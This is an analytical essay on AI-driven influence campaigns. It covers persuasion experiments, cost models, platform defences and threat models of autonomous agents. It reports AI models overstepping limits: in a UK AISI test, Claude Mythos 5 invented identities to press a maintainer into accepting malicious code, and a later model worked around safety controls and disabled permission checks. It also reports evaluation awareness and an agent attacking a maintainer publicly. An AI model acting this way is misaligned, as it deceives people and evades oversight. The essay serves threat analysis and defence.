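A larger test gave a fairly reassuring result. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. In mid-July, they put the questions to six popular chatbots.

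On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures, so it isn't comparable with the 5% in the Harvard study. Chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered.

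Timing may explain much of the difference from the Talarico case. NewsGuard had already published or prepared fact-checks of all 15 stories, so the voids had at least begun to close. It asked about Talarico within 24 hours of the video, when Lead Stories had only just reached the real Lewis. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR about research that fits this explanation. In it, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, and fact-checks in the training data could greatly improve their answers.

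Influential people prompt others to ask chatbots about a story, and the journalists among them produce the reporting that lets a chatbot answer correctly. A false story that spreads widely enough to make many people curious also attracts fact-checkers, so an influence operator's best opportunity is the short period before the fact-checks appear.

### Private conversation

An AI persona that talks to people individually doesn't need a feed or a famous person to spread its message. It can answer each person's objections and continue for as long as that person will listen. Experiments show that such conversations can be very persuasive.

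*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. The three experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, and a model that the researchers had optimised for persuasion moved them about 16. Talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short AI-written message, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

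Voting choices can be harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before three national elections. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In 2025, chatbots in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants) shifted voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points.

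Like the earlier experiments on AI propaganda, these studies measure persuasion but not reach, since the participants had signed up and were paid. A fake persona that messages strangers has to get their attention first, and most people don't reply to unknown accounts that message them about political issues such as tariffs.

#### The cost of a changed mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 5% of people who complete a conversation change their minds. This is only a rough conversion, because the experiments measured average shifts on a scale. Assume also that 40% of the effect remains after a month, that each conversation costs 10 cents to run, and that each unsolicited message costs 1 cent once the operator has paid for accounts and replaced those that platforms ban.

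| How the operator gets a conversation | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded | Cost per person still persuaded after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person is already talking to the AI | $0.10 | $2 | $5 |
| 1 in 100 strangers agrees to talk | $1.10 | $22 | $55 |
| The operator pays each person $3 | $3.10 | $62 | $155 |
| 1 in 1,000 strangers agrees to talk | $10.10 | $202 | $505 |

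Persuading one person would cost $2 if a captive audience like the experiments' could be recruited for free. If only 1 in 1,000 strangers agrees to talk, the cost rises to about $200, nearly all of it spent on finding people, so making the AI free to run would save only 1%. Making the AI twice as persuasive would halve the cost in every row, but persuading 10,000 people would still take 100 million messages, down from 200 million, and platforms would probably notice either volume.

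Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues made a more careful estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). They ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and then simulated the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot. They estimated a total cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaign methods, but found that traditional methods were much easier to scale up.

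The advantage of conversation over a plain message is also small compared with these differences in the cost of attention. If a conversation persuades about 1.5 times as many people as a short text, it is worth paying for only if getting someone to talk costs less than 1.5 times as much as getting someone to read. It is hard for conversation to compete with a feed that delivers a thousand views for a few dollars, even if most viewers barely pay attention.

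#### Borrowed relationships

Operators can get people's attention more easily by using a relationship that already exists. In the MEK case, they impersonated a real activist and talked to his contacts, who had good reason to answer him. The audience still came from a human, though an unwilling one. This method works well against a few chosen people but poorly against a nation, because each stolen identity reaches only that person's contacts.

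A willing influencer brings many more conversations. If a podcaster with a million listeners recommends a chatbot and 1% of them try it, the operator gets 10,000 conversations. At the 5% rate above, 500 people change their minds. If 1 in 1,000 strangers agrees to talk, the operator would have to send 10 million messages to get as many conversations. The recommendation saves the roughly $100,000 those messages would cost, so persuasive AI gives an operator one more reason to pay for an amplifier.

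The situation in the first row of the table can also occur in practice. People already ask popular chatbots their own questions, including political ones, so the companies that run them don't have to recruit anybody. An outsider can influence those conversations only indirectly, for example by filling a data void. A company that slanted its own chatbot, or a government that forced it to, would already have an audience, much as RT does when it broadcasts a Russian government story.

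## What does this change in threat models of autonomous AI agents?

In the campaigns described so far, people chose the aim, even when AI agents did most of the work. Threat models also include an agent that seeks influence to serve a goal nobody gave it. Such an agent might try to turn the public against shutting it down, or build support for giving AI systems more freedom. Both kinds of agent would need an audience, but they would start from different positions.

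### Who sets the goal

An agent run by an operator can draw on the operator's money, contacts and sometimes media outlets. In a Lawfare conversation with DiResta and others, two Vanderbilt University researchers discussed documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas.

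Operator-run agents can already produce content and open accounts by themselves, as the autonomous Chinese and Iranian campaigns did. Some mass-produced AI videos have got their first views from feeds, though it's rarely clear whether an agent or a person ran the accounts. In the best-documented cases, people still did much of the work of getting others to spread the content. The Iranian operators who placed nearly 100 articles used ChatGPT to polish and pitch them, but ran the operation themselves. Chatbots have changed the beliefs of paid participants, but nobody has shown that an autonomous campaign changed the public's beliefs.

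There is no well-documented case of an agent running an influence campaign for its own ends. The nearest evidence comes from agents that did things nobody had asked for while working on an assigned task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one such case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

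In one UK AISI test run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), it invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. This was a small attempt at synthetic consensus, aimed at one person who could distribute the code to many others. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

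Mythos 5 tried to deceive a human gatekeeper to finish an assigned task, though nobody had suggested deception. Anthropic found something similar when it reviewed other incidents in cybersecurity tests. Claude models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". An agent assigned to win support could cause the same trouble, even if it had no goals of its own.

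Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one later model with two sets of safeguards, describes a search for independent goals. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored during staff use, the model worked around safety controls or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. It did so to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

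#### Different starting positions

An AI agent pursuing its own goals would have to get money and accounts without its developer noticing. It couldn't ask a state broadcaster for airtime, as a Russian operator can. If it used fake accounts, it would have as few viewers as any other newcomer and fewer ways to pay for help.

A model that runs a popular chatbot could have a large advantage, however, because it already has an audience and could slant its answers without needing an amplifier. The main obstacles would be its training and its developer's monitoring, and an argument about fake accounts with no followers is no reason to expect either to work.

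Some goals also need very little reach. An agent that wants more computing power or weaker supervision may only need to persuade an administrator or a manager. The bottleneck claim is about influence over large populations, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the threat from an agent that targets a few people with authority.

### Anthropic's campaign test

Anthropic also tests how well its models could run a campaign for a malicious operator. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, the company introduced the test with Claude Mythos Preview, updated it for Claude Opus 5, and used the updated version on Mythos 5.1.

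Anthropic's rules define two levels of capability for harmful manipulation:

- **Tier 1:** the model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors.
- **Tier 2:** the model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

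Neither definition specifies how many people the campaign must reach. A model could in principle meet both by manipulating a small group.

Anthropic tests the model in a simulation of several social media platforms. The model must run a campaign over several simulated weeks, using tools to obtain accounts, post and track results. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often they can post, so the model has to adapt. The campaign's goal in the two scenarios is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and to inflame divisions within a country, respectively.

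Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, for 48 runs per model. Harder levels have more personas, a different set of platforms and a longer campaign. The table gives the median score at the hardest level, out of 32.

| Model (helpful-only version) | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
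| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

A helpful-only version has had less training to refuse harmful requests, so it better shows what the model can do. The fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario. The scores therefore apply most directly to someone who has removed a model's safeguards or uses a comparable model that never had them.

Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it associates with Tier 2, but classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the model scored near the highest level the simulation can measure. With only 2.5 points left in one scenario and 3.5 in the other, the test can't clearly separate a model just below the threshold from one well above it.

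The other reason is that Claude played the people the campaign targeted. Tier 2 depends partly on whether a person comes to trust the model and whether a change of belief lasts, and simulated users can't show either. The agent and its audience may also share habits of reasoning that make the audience unusually easy for the agent to predict.

The result is good evidence that the model can organise a campaign, but much weaker evidence that the campaign would find an audience. A model with a high score could still run a real campaign that almost nobody sees, because a test with simulated users can't show whether a real editor would run the story or whether a podcaster with a million listeners would open the message.

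The poor reach of past operations also does not show that Mythos 5.1 would do badly. Anthropic's report on misuse up to August 2026 covers influence operations as well as areas such as fraud and hacking, and only one of its cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Real operations have mostly shown what weaker models can do for people of varying skill.

The September scores are for a previous-generation model, which Anthropic has since replaced. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the new models on 9 November 2026. Their system card has its own section on influence campaigns, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers when reviewing the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

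Simulations may also become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of its behavioural audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hasn't reported how much this awareness changes what the model does. The audits covered behaviour in general, not influence campaigns, but a model that recognises a simulated platform might hold back, or might exploit features that a real platform doesn't have.

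### Agents that coordinate

Anthropic's test gives one model a whole campaign to run, while *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studies how separate agents work together. Researchers from the University of Southern California and two other universities built a small social network of 50 agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators that promoted a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users based on real Twitter profiles, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

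The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and suggest tactics, and another agent ranked the suggestions. The researchers ran each arrangement three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group planning |
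|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Ordinary users' reshares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Diversity of the ordinary audience (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were increased coordination nearly as much as letting them plan together. If this holds for more capable agents, investigators can't rely on finding messages in which agents agree on a plan. However, according to the paper's appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also explicitly told the agents to coordinate, so they may have been following those instructions as well as reacting to the names.

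Better coordination brought more reshares from ordinary users, but the audience didn't become more diverse. Even the increase in reshares is hard to generalize to a real platform, because the simulation made it easy for posts to be seen. Operators ran a fifth of all accounts, which would be 100 million accounts on a platform with 500 million users. Half of the posts recommended to each agent came from a random sample of accounts it didn't follow, so operators reached strangers without having to attract attention first.

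The simulation also had no large accounts. With 50 agents, none could have more than 49 followers, so the operators had no celebrity to win over. Orlando and colleagues list the small scale and the use of a single language model as limitations. Their experiment provides evidence about how agents divide up work and support one another, but, like Anthropic's, it does not measure pickup by people with large audiences.

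### A chain of probabilities

An invented example shows why the missing measurement matters so much. Suppose a campaign succeeds only if it gets through four stages:

- It produces suitable content, with probability 0.9.
- Enough of its accounts survive, with probability 0.5.
- A high-reach person picks up the content, with probability 0.02.
- The resulting attention has the intended effect, with probability 0.1.

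If the stages are independent, the probability of success is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. Perfect production would raise it to 0.001, a gain of 11%. Doubling the chance of pickup from 2% to 4% would double it to 0.0018.

| Stage | Chance now | Campaign's chance if this stage never failed | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.9 | 0.001 | 1.1 times |
| Account survival | 0.5 | 0.0018 | 2 times |
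| Pickup | 0.02 | 0.045 | 50 times |
| Effect | 0.1 | 0.009 | 10 times |

A model could improve from poor to perfect on a test that mainly measures the first two stages while most of the uncertainty about its real influence remained. In this example, the two stages together can improve the result by a factor of at most 2.2.

This calculation is for a single campaign, but ten independent campaigns would have about a 0.9% chance of at least one success. Low production costs can therefore still matter because they allow more attempts, as in the earlier example with 10,000 posts.

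#### When the stages affect one another

Assuming that the stages are independent is convenient but probably wrong. Besides getting a campaign past the production stage, better content can make an editor more likely to accept an article and a reader more likely to believe it. Suppose perfect production also raised the chance of pickup from 2% to 3% and the chance of an effect from 10% to 12%. The campaign's chance of success would then double, to 0.0018, instead of rising by 11%. The Iranian articles are a real example of this link.

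One improvement can also undermine another. In the simulations by Orlando and colleagues, posts by coordinated agents had an average similarity score of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for posts by ordinary users. Operators also reshared the same posts as one another much more often. Platforms look for such patterns. If coordination doubled the chance of pickup but halved the chance that the accounts survived, the campaign would gain nothing.

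Averages can also mislead when a few campaigns are much more skilled than the rest. Suppose one campaign in ten has a 95% chance of keeping its accounts and an 11% chance of pickup, while the other nine have chances of 45% and 1%. The averages are still 50% and 2%, but the average chance of success is about 0.0013, compared with 0.0009 if every campaign were average. The skilled tenth would account for 72% of the successes. A threat model built on typical operations could therefore miss most of the danger, especially if one highly capable model can make many operators skilled at once.

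The chain also treats pickup as essential, although a recommender system can bypass it.

### How an agent might win a human amplifier

An agent could try to raise the chance of pickup by offering amplifiers something they want. The evidence that this works is uneven.

Material that human amplifiers find useful has the best record of being spread. Editors need articles and creators need things to post, so neither has to sympathise with the sender. An agent could presumably do more of the work that people did in the Iranian case, but it would still be difficult to place articles with outlets that check who their contributors are.

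Payment has worked for human operators, as the Tenet Media case suggests, but an agent would need money and a way to pass as a legitimate client. Flattery takes little money, and language models are good at tailoring it, but prominent people already get more praise from strangers than they can read. A fake audience that consistently likes one kind of post may be more effective than a fan letter, because some creators treat likes as a sign that a source is credible. Little direct evidence shows how well payment or flattery works when an agent acts alone.

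Agents have also attracted attention by being AI. The best-known cases are quite different from covert propaganda.

#### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an AI-run X account that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, created in 2024. Its strange and often obscene posts amused people in the technology industry. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency based on one of its running jokes, and the account promoted it. Within weeks, the currency had a market value of hundreds of millions of dollars.

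The Truth Terminal account shows that an AI persona can gain followers, money and a famous supporter without pretending to be human. But Ayrey built and looked after it, Andreessen brought it to a wider audience, and traders had a financial reason to keep talking about it.

#### Moltbook

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum meant for AI agents, with humans as spectators. Screenshots of agents apparently discussing religion, consciousness and their owners spread widely within days. Prominent people in technology, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, drew attention to the forum.

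The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents and that humans could post as agents, so some of the agents' apparent independence was doubtful. Either way, the agents' posts reached the public mostly because people found them funny or frightening enough to share.

#### The matplotlib agent

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI. The agent's anonymous owner later said nobody had told it to write the post.

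Much of the attention to the attack came from Shambaugh's account of it, which spread among programmers and into the news. The agent's accusation reached far more people than it would have otherwise, but mostly as part of a story about a badly behaved AI, and matplotlib did not merge the agent's code change.

#### The limits of notoriety

People with existing audiences provided most of the reach in all three cases. This fits version (b) of the claim, that high-reach humans are the main way past the distribution limit. None of them had to be deceived or paid. An agent that does something outrageous can be amplified simply because what it did makes a good story.

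Notoriety is a poor tool for most influence operations, however. It depends on people knowing that an AI is involved, which an operation using a fake Texan voter has to hide. It also wears off, since an AI insulting a programmer was news the first time but probably won't be the thousandth. And the people who amplify the story decide how to tell it, so they may cast the agent as a villain. That could be worse than no attention for an agent whose goal is public sympathy, though perhaps not for one whose goal is only money or confusion.

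### Will amplifiers stay hard to win?

On one of two reasonable readings of this evidence, humans are a lasting limit on AI-driven influence. Influential people have little spare attention, and AI can send them more messages but can't give them more time to read them. They also have reputations to protect and become more suspicious after each exposed fake.

On the other reading, human amplifiers limit AI agents only until the agents learn to persuade them. An agent can study a podcaster's past episodes, offer something relevant and wait for months. It can also approach thousands of people and reuse the approaches that work. In experiments on political persuasion, researchers have already made chatbots considerably more persuasive, and Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to adapt to the responses they get.

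The disagreement is largely about who learns faster. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent approaches, and the first has a 2% chance of success.

| Chance of success after each approach | Chance on the 20th approach | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth, as amplifiers grow wary | 0.3% | 16% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 33% |
| Rises by a tenth, as the agent improves | 12% | 70% |

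If amplifiers learn faster, persistence can raise the chance of success only so far. In the top row, even an unlimited number of approaches would give only about an 18% chance of success. In the bottom row, an agent that keeps making approaches is likely to succeed.

Learning from real amplifiers could be slow, because success is rare. An agent would need to try two pitches about 3,800 times each to tell, by the usual statistical standards, one that works 3% of the time from one that works 2% of the time. There may not be that many suitable journalists in a country, and those who received the pitches might tell each other about them. Agents on a recommender system get much faster feedback, since every video produces data on how long people watched.

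An agent could instead practise on simulated journalists as often as needed. The skill might not carry over to real ones, and the same uncertainty left Anthropic's Tier 2 result inconclusive. An agent might also learn from replies, which are more common than published stories, but a polite reply doesn't commit a journalist to publishing.

Researchers could measure this without deceiving anyone who hadn't agreed to it. They could recruit editors, podcasters and holders of large accounts who consent to receive some disguised pitches over the following months. Some pitches would come from an agent working alone, some from people using AI and some from people without it. Participants would handle them as usual, and researchers would step in before anything was published. The second reading would be favoured if the agent's success rate rose with each generation of models while participants kept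 learning about its tricks, and the first if the rate stayed flat or fell.

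## Where along the chain is it best to intervene?

The pickup formula suggests that it could be a mistake to concentrate on influential people and ignore the mass of AI posts, even if those people supply most of a campaign's audience. In the earlier example with independent chances, a campaign published 100,000 posts, and each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of being shared by a large account.

| Defence | Posts | Chance of pickup per post | Expected pickups | Chance of at least one |
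|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 99% |
| Halve the chance of pickup | 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Halve the posts | 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Halve both | 50,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1.25 | 71% |
| Remove nine posts in ten | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 39% |

A tenfold cut in the chance of pickup would also lower the last figure to 39%, so the better target is whichever is easier to cut. Software can delete posts in bulk, but nobody knows how to make every podcaster and politician ten times more careful. Volume controls can therefore matter even if human amplifiers supply nearly the whole audience. However, halving the chance of pickup achieves more than the last column shows, because it also halves the expected audience from pickups.

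Volume controls do much less when the extra posts weren't helping the campaign. If every post pushes the same story, and that story has a 10% chance of appealing to large accounts, removing 90% of the posts still leaves about a 10% chance that one of those accounts will pick it up. If there are still as many posts as amplifiers can take in, the chance doesn't change at all, because each remaining post gets more attention. More careful amplifiers would still help in both cases.

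### Production and accounts

AI companies can act earliest, by banning operators who use their models. Bans take few resources and remove nothing from public view. But a banned operator can switch to a downloadable model, like those behind the autonomous Chinese and Iranian campaigns. Operators' requests can also look innocent, since a real columnist may ask a chatbot for much the same help as an operator writing as an invented journalist.

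Platforms can look for coordination instead. Schroeder and colleagues want them to run detectors continuously, with public audits, and to search for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. A platform that judges behaviour doesn't have to decide what is true. However, real activists also post the same thing at the same time, and operators could train agents to imitate these activists.

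When fake accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag more real users than fakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to a campaign, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of real users. Out of a million accounts, it flags 900 fakes and 9,990 real people. A platform that deleted them all would silence about eleven real users for every fake account it removed. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label suspicious posts and let users hide them. Wrongly labelling a post does less harm than wrongly banning a user, though a swarm of fake accounts could file false reports to get its opponents' posts labelled.

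In StratCom COE's largest test, platforms removed just over half of the fake accounts it identified. If that halved a campaign's posts, the chance of a pickup would fall only from 99% to 92%. Removing nine-tenths of the posts instead of half would lower the chance by another 53 percentage points, so enforcement can look nearly useless until it becomes quite thorough.

Identity checks would make fake accounts scarcer. Schroeder and colleagues warn against real-name rules, because dissidents and whistleblowers rely on anonymity and millions of people online have no identification. They prefer checks, perhaps with a symbolic fee, that confirm an account belongs to a person but let that person post anonymously. A fee of $1 a month per account would cost an operator with 10,000 accounts $10,000 a month. That might ruin a spammer, but a state-backed operator could probably afford it, since RT allegedly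 sent Tenet Media about $9.7 million in less than a year. Operators could also hijack accounts that have passed the checks.

Other proposals aim to reduce the profits. Platforms could withhold revenue from content that swarms spread and discount fake engagement when they rank posts. This would hurt the TikTok spammers who post whatever earns money, and it would restrict little speech, since anyone could still post. But fake accounts inflate the engagement figures from which platforms earn revenue, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest that advertising markets and app stores drop platforms that don't comply. They also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

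### Slowing a story that is already spreading

Once real people share a story, deleting the campaign's accounts no longer stops it. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy et al., 2022) simulates what a platform could do at that point. It fits a model to about 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misleading stories about the 2020 US election, then reruns the bursts with different measures in place. In the model, a story's "virality" rises with the follower counts of the people who post about it and fades with time.

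| Simulated measure | Fall in total posts about the stories |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts on the topic after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove all posts on the topic after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Cut virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Nudge all users to share 10% less misinformation | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |

The modest combination cut the virality of 5% of content by 10% after two hours and removed a fifth of that content after four hours. It also included the 10% nudge, kept existing bans, and applied the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. Each part was weak, but together they prevented about half of the posts.

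In the simulation, slowing a story by 10% does almost as much as deleting everything at the same moment, but the 10% is a cut in virality, which can reduce posting by much more than 10%. The model's expected number of posts in each five-minute step is exp(α + β*v*), where *v* is virality and α and β are constants fitted to each burst. If β*v* is 5, a 10% cut in *v* reduces the next step's expected posts by 39%. A platform that only showed a story to 10% fewer people shouldn't expect the simulated result.

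The evidence on bans is less clear. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that removing 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021 would have cut posts by 30%, but the interval printed beside that figure is 10.2% to 22.7%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. A three-strikes rule based on follower counts had a pronounced effect only when it covered accounts with as few as about 10,000 followers, which would mean banning tens of thousands of people. This fits the estimate from the 2020 election images that accounts with 10,000 to 100,000 followers supplied the largest part of the audience.

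Their rule counted any share as a strike, including a retweet. A rule that punished only original posts would let large accounts share posts from disposable accounts without penalty, and AI makes such accounts very easy to create.

The simulation counts posts on one platform, not views or beliefs. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also expected their model to fail for stories with heavy news coverage, such as the false claims about Dominion voting machines. The simulation therefore can't show how well these measures work once journalists are amplifying a story.

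### Removing the biggest spreaders

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. Stefan McCabe, David Lazer and colleagues studied the effects in a 2024 paper in Nature. Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* reports that Twitter removed 1,361 of the 599,686 American users in the researchers' panel between 8 and 12 January. Those users were about 0.2% of the panel but had shared 24% of its misinformation.

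Esterling (2022), one of the researchers, said in a talk titled *Deplatforming Right-Wing Extremists on Twitter Following the January 6 Insurrection* that the study used a sharp regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a sudden jump at the moment of an intervention. Misinformation fell sharply, partly because the people who had shared so much of it were banned. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that those people's followers also retweeted less of it, and that some QAnon followers left voluntarily. The drop in followers' retweets is what one would expect if the banned accounts had been supplying other people with things to share.

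The attack and the enormous news coverage of it may also have made people more careful about what they shared. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't reliably identify how large the effect was. The effect may also have faded. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a sharp drop in vaccine misinformation from the community that had included Trump's account, followed by a partial reversal.

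Banned users can move to other platforms, and Manoel Ribeiro, who studies content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix that more misinformation there may have offset the fall on Twitter. But influencers don't seem to take their whole audience with them. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) estimates that 165 bans of 101 influencers had reduced attention to them by 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia a year later. Platforms often ban people at the height of a scandal, though, when attention would have fallen anyway, and the statistical comparison may not fully correct for that.

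The strongest reason for caution is that prominent accounts belong to real people with political views. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) followed 1,778 Twitter users through the same bans and compared them with similar Reddit users. Only conservatives were significantly less likely to remain active on Twitter. The news links that Twitter users shared became more extreme at first, by about the distance between the Washington Post and HuffPost, then drifted towards the centre. Reddit users didn't show this pattern. Even a neutral rule will remove more people from one party if that party's supporters break it more often, and those supporters may notice only that more of them were removed.

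### Correcting posts in public

Community Notes leave the speaker's post up and add a correction beneath it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X for which users proposed notes in spring 2023. X eventually displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The study compared each of those posts with a weighted mix of posts that had spread similarly but never had a note displayed.

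After a note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because notes appeared late. The figures imply that about three-quarters of the expected reposts came before the note. The fastest quarter of notes, which appeared within 12 hours, cut total reposts by 25%. The slowest quarter, which took more than 47 hours, had almost no effect on total reposts.

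Notes also seemed to discourage people further along a chain of reshares more than people who got the post directly from its author. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that those closest to an author may share the author's beliefs or feel more loyal. If so, notes are least effective on the direct audience that makes a large account valuable to a campaign.

Recent studies suggest that notes are still slow. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines posts that users asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. On the 968 of these posts that eventually displayed a note, the first note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 11% displayed one within an hour. Fortune (2025) cites an average of 14 days for notes in general, though a few very late notes can raise an average. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) also cites a finding that X displayed no note on 91% of the posts for which someone had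 proposed one.

AI has made Community Notes easier to write. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that the paper's team runs at X's parent company. It produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. AI writers have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% since September 2025. The notes also seem to be good. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers published 1,614 AI-written notes on X, and raters across the political spectrum judged them more favourably than human notes on the same posts.

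People still have to rate notes before X displays them, and there aren't enough ratings for every note. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 while ratings per note fell by 35%, which implies that total ratings rose by only about 3%. Human raters are therefore a bottleneck for corrections too, though not a strict one. In Miller and colleagues' study, the AI writer's notes made up 52% of those displayed but used only 22% of ratings, because it predicted which notes would succeed and deleted those that were doing badly.

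A community note can limit a post's reach without changing the poster's later behavior or following. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) bases the finding in its title on 57,935 real and simulated corrections. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) finds that corrected accounts keep their followers. An amplifier corrected for sharing one fake therefore remains just as useful for spreading the next.

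Notes can also be manipulated. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, an opinion on Meta's plan to expand its version beyond the United States, raises the concern that coordinated disinformation networks could abuse the system. A swarm that can pass as voters with differing views could also pass as a similarly varied group of raters.

### Training, warnings and disclosure

Creators could learn to check material before they share it. In the UNESCO survey, 62% said they didn't, but few trials have tested training. In a field experiment that Matt Motta, Yuning Liu and Amanda Yarnell published in 2024, TikTok creators who received evidence-based guides on mental health became more likely to use that material in their videos. This shows that some creators will use good material if they are given it, but getting them to reject a tempting fake is harder.

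Platforms would also have to decide whom to train or warn. *Easy-access online social media metrics can foster the identification of misinformation sharing* (Számely, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024) looked for simple signs that a Twitter user shares unreliable news. Having more followers was one, but an increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of being in the least reliable 30% by only 1.3 percentage points. A warning based on follower count would therefore go mostly to the wrong people. The main analysis also left out verified accounts and those with more than 10,000 followers, the accounts a campaign would most like to recruit.

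A platform could instead warn the owner of a large account when a network under investigation starts tagging or messaging the account. The platform wouldn't have to judge the owner, who would remain free to share the material. Some owners will share it despite the warning. A politician who posts an AI video of himself dropping sludge on protesters knows it isn't real, so training him to recognise fakes wouldn't stop him.

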